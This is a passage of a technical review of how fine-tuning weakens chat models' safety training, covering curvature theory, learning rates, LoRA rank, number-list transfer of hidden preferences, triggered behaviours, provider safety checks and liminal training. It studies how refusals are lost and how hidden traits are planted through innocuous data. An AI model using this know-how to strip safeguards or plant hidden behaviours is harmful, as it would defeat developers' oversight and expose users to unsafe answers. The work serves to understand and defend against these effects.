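Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharp directions, the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path toward them. They also assume that training follows a smooth path of plain gradient descent and that the original model is perfectly trained for safety, although they say a weaker version of the second assumption would be enough. The law holds only early in training.

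The loss of safety that the paper calls inevitable follows only if the third condition holds. The paper doesn't measure that bending for any real dataset because doing so takes too much computation. For a model trained on its own samples, the average gradient at the start is zero, so the theory predicts no drift of this kind. For random digits, the push should fade once the model has learned their distribution.

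Compliance in Cao and colleagues' runs didn't grow as the fourth power of the number of steps either. The median rise doubled from 9 points at step 25 to 18 at step 50 and then leveled off, whereas under the law, doubling the steps would multiply the harm by 16. This doesn't clearly refute the law, since compliance is a different quantity from the safety loss in the theorem and 25 steps may already be too late for the law to apply.

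The paper's experiments test other parts of the theory. The team confirmed that a few directions dominate $F$ in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, then scored each finished fine-tune by how far its weights moved along those directions. After full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated models trained on harmful advice from those trained on harmless data, but it failed for one set of 100 Alpaca examples. For adapters, it didn't track harm reliably. Developers can't use the score to predict harm before training because calculating it requires the actual weight change.

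Guo and colleagues also measured $F$. They found that safety training makes refusals less sharp, lowering the largest value by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then made the last layer sharper again, by a factor of 11.2 in one of its matrices. Both teams found that a few directions dominate, which can happen even when all the values are small, so their results need not conflict.

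Part of the change in sharpness may also follow directly from the change in how likely refusals are. Guo and colleagues computed $F$ from the gradients of refusals. For a one-token refusal with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1 - p$, and $F$ grows with its square. If safety training raises $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99, the square falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, even if nothing else in the network changes. Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely raises $F$ again, so the greater sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. This wouldn't explain why the increase was limited to the last layers, though.

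### Readout, and a test for a return

Post-training can change how a model uses what it represents. *Represented but misread* compares six base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgment. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated human texts from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When they judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

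For authorship, the change came during SFT in the two models with a checkpoint for each stage. From the middle layers on, it was at the positions after the text. Copying hidden states from one checkpoint to another at those positions transferred the change, but copying the states of the text itself did not. Adding only about 2,000 labeled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations was enough to shift the readout, improving the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversing them on chat messages.

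These results agree with Cao and colleagues' and Guo and colleagues' that much of the information the model represents about its input survives, but the way the model uses it to produce an answer changes. The studies differ on where this change happens. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the last layers. In Cao and colleagues' models, the runs with weakened refusals separated from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. *Represented but misread* traces the authorship change to weights in the early layers. These findings may be compatible, because a changed weight in an early layer can alter hidden states halfway through the network and affect the choice of words only at the end. The geometry account neither supports nor contradicts the other findings here, because it addresses which weight changes should do harm, not what information the model still represents.

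None of this shows that the model has returned to an earlier checkpoint, because base models already separate harmful from harmless requests internally. A model that had fully reverted to its base version could still pass the test at the end of the request. The template position is more informative. For a model family with public checkpoints, researchers could record the hidden states at that position in the SFT, DPO and digit-trained models, then compute the reversion fraction from those states instead of from behavior. OLMo 2 13B would be a good choice because Cao and colleagues have already fitted probes on its final version.

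Copying states from one checkpoint into another would add a causal test. If training on digits had returned a model to its SFT checkpoint, replacing its template states with those from the SFT checkpoint should hardly change its answers.

### One shift for every persona

Fine-tuning may also change all of a model's possible characters together. In a small exploratory project, researchers had chat models play 48 to 200 roles and averaged the hidden states for each role into a persona vector. They compared the vectors before and after narrow fine-tunes, most of which had made the model broadly malicious.

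In each fine-tune, the personas moved largely together, and every persona's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. The same happened in two controls, one that stayed well behaved and one that became incoherent but not malicious, so the shared shift seems to come with narrow fine-tuning in general. A better indicator of malice was how much further the assistant persona had moved than the others.

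The sample is small, with three to five fine-tunes per model family, and only the Qwen family had enough for a significance test. The researchers call their results preliminary. They interpret the shared shift as a sign that the model's characters have been corrupted, but caution that it isn't definitive evidence, since the well-behaved control shifted too. The shift could just reflect a new answer style. Each vector averages over the model's own answers, so if fine-tuning made all answers shorter or plainer, every persona would move in the same direction.

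In Cao and colleagues' measurements, only the harmful requests moved, so a uniform shift can't explain their models' lost refusals either. If every hidden state moved by the same vector $v$, the probe scores of harmful and harmless requests would all change by $w \cdot v$, and $d'$ would stay the same.

### Overlap between weight updates

If every fine-tune changed the weights in similar directions, unrelated datasets might have similar side effects. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) offers a way to check this. Altaf trained all the weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four datasets with about the same number of tokens: instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled.

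For each weight matrix, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of the change and measured how much they overlapped between two runs. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold these directions as columns, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U_A^{\top} U_B \rVert^2}{16}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. This measure ignores sign, so an update and its exact opposite overlap completely. The cosine between two whole updates keeps the sign.

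| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different seeds | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Instructions, Wikipedia and code, compared in pairs | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.003 to 0.006 |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 | |

Fine-tuning runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code overlapped four to six times more than chance, but their cosines were close to zero. Fine-tuning tends to use some of the same directions whatever the data, but how it moves along them depends on the data.

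This limits how much shared directions can explain. The Fisher formula gives the same value for a change of $\Delta$ as for $-\Delta$, so two runs that move a model in opposite ways along a sharp direction could both make it less like the original model. Shared directions could therefore account for general side effects, such as the weaker length readout that Cao and colleagues found even in runs where the model kept refusing.

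Something in the fine-tuning data must determine the direction in which refusal behavior shifts. To first order, if a shift along a shared direction makes refusals less likely, the opposite shift makes them more likely. If the signs were random, the same dataset should weaken refusals in some runs and not in others. But training adapters on Alpaca weakened refusals in every run, across all eight models and three seeds, and training on MedQA did so in none.

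A return to an earlier checkpoint would need even more agreement, since the new update would have to point against the one from preference training. For weights, the reversion fraction is

$$R = -\cos(\Delta, d)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the change that preference training made. In Altaf's Qwen runs, training on code moved the weights 4.6 times as far as DPO did. Suppose that such an update had a cosine of $-0.005$ with the DPO change, an invented figure about as large as those between unrelated datasets. It would undo only 2.3% of that change while moving the model several times as far in other directions. Behavior might still return, as refusals did in Glass and colleagues' experiment when fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights.

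Those other directions aren't random noise either. When Altaf added a random update as large as the entire post-training update to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. Post-training had changed the weights by the same amount and produced a working assistant.

Shuffled text is the closest of these datasets to digits, since a model can learn little from it beyond how common each word is. It produced the most concentrated updates, with a single direction per matrix accounting for 9% of the squared size in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2, and Altaf couldn't explain why. If digits behave similarly, they may change a few directions strongly, some of them shared with instruction data. Digits could still weaken refusals through something more specific they share with Alpaca, such as how answers begin, but the shared directions alone are no reason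 to expect this.

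## How learning rate, training length and adapters change the result

Fine-tuning on the same data can leave a model's refusals almost intact or remove many of them, depending on the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights are trained. These settings determine how much the model can change, and the data mostly determines the direction of that change.

### How far a run can move the weights

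As in Luo and colleagues' account of forgetting, $t$ steps of Adam at a learning rate of $\eta$ move a weight by up to about $\eta t$ under a steady push and about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ under random ones. The number of steps is

$$t = \frac{E\,m}{b}$$

for $m$ examples, $E$ epochs and a batch size of $b$.

The number-list runs in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* used 10,000 examples, three epochs and an effective batch size of 66, which makes about 455 steps. The learning rate started at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and fell steadily to zero. A single adapter weight could therefore move by about 0.045 if every step pushed it in the same direction, but only by about 0.0025 if the directions were random.

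Under Adam, a larger batch doesn't make each step larger, but it reduces the number of steps per epoch. Raising the batch size from 16 to 256 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 16, so a comparison of batch sizes at a fixed number of epochs is partly a comparison of how far the weights move.

Learning rate and steps can also be traded against each other. Suppose that learning the new task requires a steady movement of $D = \eta t$. The random movement that comes with it is

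$$\eta\sqrt{t} = \sqrt{\eta D}$$

Training at a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps gives the same $D$ and about a third of the random movement. Slower training should therefore disturb unrelated behavior less for the same amount of learning. On random digits, where most of the movement soon becomes noise, extra steps only add disturbance.

### What an adapter limits

A LoRA adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 0.4% as many numbers as the full matrix. The rank limits the change to eight independent directions but doesn't limit its size.

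Suppose every entry of the change equals $\epsilon$. The change then has rank 1, so 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it. For an input whose entries are all 1, it shifts each output by $4{,}096\,\epsilon$. If the entries of the change were instead $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, they would mostly cancel, and each output would typically shift by only $64\,\epsilon$. For some inputs, this rank-1 change therefore has 64 times the effect of a random one with entries of the same size.

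Trained adapters can be similarly concentrated. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in each adapter matrix was enough to reproduce most of the animal preferences that Qwen2.5-7B picked up from number lists. Adapters can also greatly weaken refusals. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful-answer rates from 1–5% to 19–31%.

The rank also affects how fast an adapter learns at a given learning rate. $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at small random values, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Each row of $A$ turns the input into one number, of typical size $c$. Adam's first step then sets every entry of $B$ to about $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, whichever lowers the loss. For a single training example, all $r$ contributions to an output push the same way, and the output changes by about

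$$\frac{\alpha}{r} \times r \times \eta c = \alpha\,\eta\,c$$

The rank cancels out of the formula, so adapters of different ranks move the output equally far on the first step if they have the same $\alpha$. But many researchers set $\alpha = r$, which makes a rank-256 adapter's first step move the output 128 times as far as a rank-2 adapter's. Later steps also change $A$, so the formula applies only to the start of training.

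In full fine-tuning, the same kind of step changes each output by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of all 4,096 inputs. For $\alpha = 8$ and common starting values of $A$, this change is several hundred times as large as the one from the adapter's first step. This is why people train adapters at higher learning rates, and why we learn little from comparing the two methods at the same rate.

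### How much of the safety loss comes from the settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the harm that others had blamed on harmless data. They fine-tuned chat models on Dolly and Alpaca with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of batches combined into each step and numbers of epochs, then compared a standard run with the best-tuned one. The table shows results for models trained on Dolly and tested on harmful requests from AdvBench and both harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate requests.

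| Model | AdvBench, harmful answers: standard | Tuned | WildJailbreak, harmful answers: standard | Tuned | Harmless prompts answered: standard | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 82.9% | 77.6% |

Tuning removed most of the harm on plain requests but much less on elaborate ones. The tuned models also answered fewer harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more in general. For Llama 2, the chat quality score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 with Dolly, so the tuned model hadn't simply learned less. With Alpaca, harmful answers fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but chat quality also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

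Changing the data had an even larger effect. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, the model gave no harmful answers on the same kind of test. With 50,000 examples, 0.19% of its answers were harmful. The reason is unclear, but a few refusals in the data could be enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Glass and colleagues estimated that about 0.1% of the answers in OpenOrca, a related dataset, are refusals. At that rate, 15,000 examples would include about 15 refusals. Guo and colleagues restored a model's refusals with ten safety examples.

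Larger batches also reduced harmful answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to more stable training, though the smaller number of steps may explain part of it. They trained some of the slower runs for longer to compensate, but even five epochs at a batch size of 256 take less than a third as many steps as one epoch at a batch size of 16.

They also added random noise to a chat model's weights without any training. This is useful evidence about near-empty data because noise has no content. At a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, the model's safety had disappeared, while its chat quality was declining slowly. So random changes to the weights can remove refusals before they obviously damage the rest of the model.

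A typical fine-tuning run probably doesn't move that far by chance, though. If random pushes alone moved the weights, reaching 0.004 would take about

$$t = \left(\frac{0.004}{\eta}\right)^2$$

steps. At $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate Kim and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, this is 40,000 steps. At $2 \times 10^{-4}$ it is only 400. This is a rough estimate, since Adam's steps aren't independent and weights with noisy gradients move by less than $\eta$. But it suggests that random digits could damage refusals through noise alone if someone used an adapter's learning rate for full fine-tuning.

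### Later tests of the learning rate

The best support for the argument comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach's *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, software tool use or bar-exam questions, then measured nine abilities the model already had, including refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks.

On the tool task, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower than the most aggressive run but retained 9.27 points more on older abilities. On chemistry, choosing settings by the chemistry score alone raised that score by an extra 2.2 points but lowered scores on older abilities by another 7.1 points. Most of the losses in these experiments were on tests where the model writes its own text, including the two safety tests.

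Tuning the training settings didn't work for every task. SFT on bar-exam questions raised the bar-exam score by 23.3 points but lowered performance on older abilities by 9.9 points. None of the settings that kept that drop within three points raised the bar-exam score by more than 7.3 points. Some tasks may require changes that conflict with what the model already does.

Joshi and colleagues recommend small batches, while Kim and colleagues found large ones safer. These results are compatible if safety depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model in total. Small batches mean many large steps when the learning rate is high, but when it is low they give the model enough steps to learn the task without moving it far.

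The distance the weights move explains only part of the result. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further gave more harmful answers. But none of the three measures of distance that Joshi and colleagues tracked separated the runs that forgot a great deal from those that didn't. The direction of movement must matter too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that as models lost safety from training on harmless data, their weights moved further in particular "danger" directions, while their position along "safety" directions stayed the same.

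The learning rate can affect the outcome even when two runs reach the same training loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained four base models of about a billion parameters on conversations at a range of learning rates. At the same loss, models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal states had rotated further from those of the base model.

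Their explanation is that a larger step brings diminishing returns on the loss but not on the side effects. Suppose that a step of size $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$ and changes the internal states by $s$. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so each unit of improvement costs 2 units of change. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095, and each unit costs only 1.05. (These numbers are invented, but the team measured curves of this shape on real models.)

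A lower learning rate doesn't always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes models that were trained on another model's responses to prevent jailbreaks but became less safe. No learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ made the models safer overall. But the training data directly concerned safety, so the models may have learned something harmful from it, which careful optimization wouldn't prevent.

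Very high learning rates can also cause damage that looks like a loss of preference training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), full fine-tuning on Alpaca at a higher learning rate lowered a model's safety score slightly and its general helpfulness score much more.

The learning rate can determine whether a safeguard works. In *AsFT* (2025), two methods that rely on extra safety data kept harmful answers rare only within a narrow range of learning rates.

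### Training length

Longer training doesn't consistently make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that Qi and colleagues saw harmful answers decrease slightly between one and five epochs, while another team saw them increase as training went on.

Both results could occur if harmful answers become more common early in training and then less common. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters on four chat models for five epochs, using mathematics, science and yes-or-no questions. Harmful answers generally increased in the first one or two epochs and then decreased. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen3 4B was safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B was less safe on average. Accuracy on the new task was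 usually highest at the end, so stopping these runs early would often have produced a less safe and less accurate model.

Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Severe forgetting began early in training in Joshi and colleagues' runs. In Cao and colleagues' adapter runs, most of the rise in harmful answers came within the first 50 steps.

Some of the harm Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured wasn't real. After training on questions with one-letter or one-word answers, Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, labeled many of these replies unsafe. A digit-trained model might answer a harmful request with a list of numbers, and its safety score would then depend on how the judge labeled the list.

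### The dispute over adapter rank

Experiments with number lists clearly show how using the same learning rate for every adapter can mislead. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues repeated the owl experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with several animals and adapters of many ranks, always with $\alpha = r$ and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The table shows how often the trained models named the animal as their favorite.

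| Adapter rank | Cat | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% | 46.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 13.5% | 37.1% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 22.0% |

The transferred preference was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, weaker at lower and higher ones, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that the transfer was an artifact of LoRA.

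A 2026 reply tested the same model with a separate learning rate for each rank and excluded models that had become incoherent. With 10,000 lists, low-rank adapters learned the preference, so the left side of the U had come from a learning rate that was too low for them. This agrees with the first-step formula, under which low ranks start more slowly when $\alpha = r$. The right side remained, since no learning rate produced the preference at rank 256 or under full fine-tuning with 10,000 lists.

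When the training data grew to 250,000 lists, adapters of every rank acquired the preference, and full fine-tuning approached their level as its data grew toward a million lists. Training for 40 epochs on the same 10,000 lists had less effect than two epochs on about 26,000 different ones, so variety mattered more than training length. In another test, which used DPO on ordinary preference pairs selected for a hidden bias toward owls, higher-rank adapters picked up more of the preference than lower-rank ones.

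Full fine-tuning can also transfer a hidden preference, but a low-rank adapter (LoRA) picks up more of it at about 10,000 examples, the size most number-list studies use. Training fewer parameters can therefore produce a larger side effect.

It's less clear whether the high-rank runs weakened the preference for cats or left it unchanged. Nief and colleagues reported a rate of 9.5% for the original model, which would make the high-rank runs' 1.2% a large drop. The reply reported about 1%, which would mean almost no change. System prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, could explain part of the gap because they strongly affect these rates. A rank-32 model trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without one. A test of near-empty data should therefore include the system prompt used in training, or it could miss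 most of the effect.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Adapters usually cost less safety than full fine-tuning when the data is ordinary instructions or code, but the size of the advantage varies.

| Model and later data | Harmful answers, adapter | Harmful answers, all weights | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 3.7% | 16.0% | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 25.6% | 47% | Cao and colleagues |
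| Qwen3 8B, Code-Alpaca | 28.4% | 62% | Cao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, another model's responses | 21.6% | 19.8% | *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* |

The learning rate also matters for the Llama result. The 16.0% comes from the standard run, and tuning brought full fine-tuning down to 4.6%, close to the adapter's 3.7%. The tuned run and the adapter also answered similar shares of the harmless prompts, 74.8% and 73.3%. In that experiment, the adapter seems to have had much the same effect as a lower learning rate.

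The Gemma model started at 5.0% and lost about the same amount of safety with full fine-tuning as with low-rank training. Its full fine-tuning used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which may have been low enough to remove the usual difference between the methods. A fair comparison would tune both methods until the models learned the new task equally well and then measure refusals. Joshi and colleagues left low-rank training for future work, so their results don't settle how the two methods compare.

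### How the behavior was installed

How a model was first taught a behavior also affects how long the behavior lasts. In one set of 2026 experiments, researchers used either full fine-tuning or adapters to teach chat models unusual responses to certain triggers, then trained the models on unrelated requests that never included the triggers. Behaviors taught by full fine-tuning generally lasted longer than those taught with adapters, though higher-rank adapters came closer to full fine-tuning. Behaviors that came only from a system prompt instruction were the most fragile.

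Researchers who install a behavior with a small adapter and watch it fade may therefore underestimate how well a developer's own preference training would last. The parallel isn't exact, because the model learned the triggered behaviors by imitating example answers, while preference training teaches by comparing answers. The later training data also had a strong style of its own, so it wasn't near-empty.

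### Longer pretraining and sensitivity

Models with more pretraining can degrade more when fine-tuned. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was up to 3% worse on a chat benchmark. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

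To find the cause, the researchers pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise harmed it. Eventually this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the falling learning rate in pretraining, not to the number of tokens alone. The argument uses a simple loss, $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A step of plain gradient descent changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$, which shrinks toward the minimum only if

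$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

A high learning rate keeps training out of sharply curved regions of the loss, and lowering the rate lets the model settle in them. A later change to the weights of size $s$ then raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. If the learning rate falls by a factor of ten, the curvature can be up to ten times larger, and the same change can raise the loss by up to ten times as much.

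Evidence from SmolLM3-3B fits this account. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Fine-tuning disturbed checkpoints from the constant phase by about the same amount, but the disturbance grew sharply in checkpoints saved after the rate began to fall. The falling rate may not be the whole cause, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining at a rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were more sensitive.

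Both teams measured base models' general abilities, not preference-trained behavior. Preference training often uses very low learning rates, which by the same reasoning could leave its effects in a sharply curved region of the loss. However, Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights, which counts against this. Fine-tuning chat models on digits, with some built from early pretraining checkpoints and others from late ones, would be a more direct test.

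### Which layers are trained

Restricting training to certain layers can change how far a learned behavior spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five chat models on unsafe answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured unsafe answers in others, such as home repairs. The two rates approximately followed a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

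The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $s$ measures how strongly the behavior spreads.

When all layers could change, adjusting the learning rate, training length, adapter rank or weight decay reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the original behavior. The models mostly stayed on the same line relating the two. Training only three layers changed the slope of that line. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training only the first three layers and 0.37 when training only the last three.

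For example, suppose a model gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time and unsafe repair advice a hypothetical 10% of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate rises to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the last layers had the shallower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons.

Sycophancy was an exception. It spread almost completely to other subjects no matter which layers the team trained, so training the late layers isn't a general way to contain side effects.

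These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kim and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues, who found that better settings preserved old behavior with little loss of learning. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the spread of something the data taught, while the other two teams measured the loss of something the model already had. If harmless instructions weakened refusals only by teaching general compliance, better settings should have helped only by making the models learn less. But for Llama 2 trained on Dolly, better settings cut harmful answers while chat quality rose. This suggests that part of the loss was avoidable disturbance rather than learned compliance, although chat quality is an imperfect measure of that learning.

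Early layers also matter for number lists. Nief and colleagues switched parts of their trained adapters on and off while the models answered. Most of the animal preference came from the feed-forward parts of the first half of the network, at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Switching the adapters off only at that word largely removed the preference. Training only the late layers on number lists might therefore block much of this transfer. It might not protect refusals, because Guo and colleagues traced their loss mainly to the last layers.

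## Fine-tuning a model for deployment without losing its trained behavior

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a chat model to turn descriptions of damage into claim codes. The training data is 10,000 short descriptions, each followed by a code such as "H-204". The team checks the codes, finds them accurate and starts using the model. Months later, another department uses the same model on a help page, where customers ask it for advice, argue with it and occasionally request something harmful. Since the fine-tuning, nobody has tested how the model handles these conversations.

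In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on short programs weakened refusals in every model, while training on exam questions didn't weaken them in any. Nobody seems to have published results for codes, so the insurer has to test its own model. It may also want a training method that puts less of the old behavior at risk.

### What providers check

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The pass marks are fixed, so a model that gives harmful answers more often than it used to can still pass. None of the categories covers tone or giving in to a user who is wrong.

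OpenAI also advises customers to run their own safety tests. But its main advice on evaluation is to hold back part of the training dataset and test the model on that, and the insurer's held-back data would contain only claim codes.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on both the training data and the finished model. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. A list of claim codes would pass this scan easily. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high. The service records only whether the customer may deploy the model, so a customer whose model passes gets no score to compare with the original model's. To make that comparison, customers can run Microsoft's separate evaluators on both models with their own prompts. These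 report the percentage of answers with undesired content.

Safety check results can also change even when the training data stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into lists of analysis steps. One model passed OpenAI's safety checks, but a later one trained on the same dataset with the same seed and settings failed them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. The fault may have been in the checks rather than the model, but the customer couldn't tell from the result.

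OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Since May 7, 2026, it has accepted jobs only from organizations that had used the service before, and its *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027, as the date they lose access. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft announced that it would be the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026. If a firm switches to an open-weight model and trains it on its own hardware, no provider checks the result.

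### Liminal training

Researchers have tested only one of the remedies discussed here, liminal training, on near-empty data. Yanagisawa and colleagues designed it to stop models from picking up hidden preferences from number lists. It adds a KL penalty to the usual loss:

$$L(\theta; t) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\, T^2 \sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(T)}_{\theta_0,k} \,\Vert\, p^{(T)}_{\theta,k}\right)$$

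Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, and the sum runs over every token $k$ in the training responses. The temperature $T = 2$ flattens both models' probabilities, so that less likely tokens count for more. The weight $\lambda$ depends on $t$, the share of training completed. For three epochs, it is

$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1, & t \le \tfrac{1}{3} \\ \tfrac{3}{2}(1-t), & t > \tfrac{1}{3} \end{cases}$$

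The penalty therefore has full strength for the first epoch and then fades to nothing.

A simplified case with $T = 1$ shows what the penalty does. If the data gives the next token the probabilities $q$ and the original model gives it $p_0$, the loss is lowest at

$$p = \frac{q + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

Suppose the original model picks 7 50% of the time, and 7 makes up 10% of the data. During the first epoch, training pulls the model toward 30%, halfway between the two. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the target moves to 10%, so the model can still fully learn the data.

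Ordinary fine-tuning on number lists from teacher models with a favorite animal raised the probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for liminal training. These averages understate the effect because some probabilities fell. The average absolute change over the 60 pairs of model and animal was 5.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.4 with liminal training. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of naming an eagle rose from 0.5% to 51.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed at 0.5% with liminal training. The largest change with liminal training was 3.5 points, for ravens in Gemma.

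The method was less effective on worked mathematics solutions, where it reduced the average rise from 3.3 points to 0.9. Gemma's probability of naming a wolf still rose from 3% to 23%, compared with 57% after ordinary training. On average, the models gained 22.2 points in mathematics with the penalty and 23.0 without it, but the penalty reduced Llama's gain by 7.3 points.

The team compared schedules by training a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions written in French and then asking it questions in English. Before training, the model answered 29.3% of the mathematics problems correctly, and a language detector classified 5.5% of its answers to the English questions as French.

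| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal schedule | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Throughout, at full strength | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that an early penalty works best, and the accuracy figures support this. The French figures are weaker evidence because they are averages over the whole training run, so the score for a penalty that starts in the last epoch includes the bad results from the two epochs before it.

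Liminal training needs one extra pass through the model at each step, plus memory for a second set of token probabilities. With a LoRA adapter it needs no second copy of the model, since switching the adapter off gives the original.

For someone worried about refusals, the main limitation is that the penalty covers only the training responses. It doesn't penalize a weight change that makes refusals less likely but leaves the predictions for numbers unchanged. The team measured animal preferences and one matter of style, and it didn't try the penalty on random numbers, which had changed the models' favorites much more than the models' own lists did.

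### A penalty on other prompts

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, apply the penalty to different prompts. Their method, persona-preserving regularization, trains the model on the new task under one system prompt, $s_{\text{train}}$, and penalizes any change in its answers under another, $s_{\text{default}}$, which is normally the model's default:

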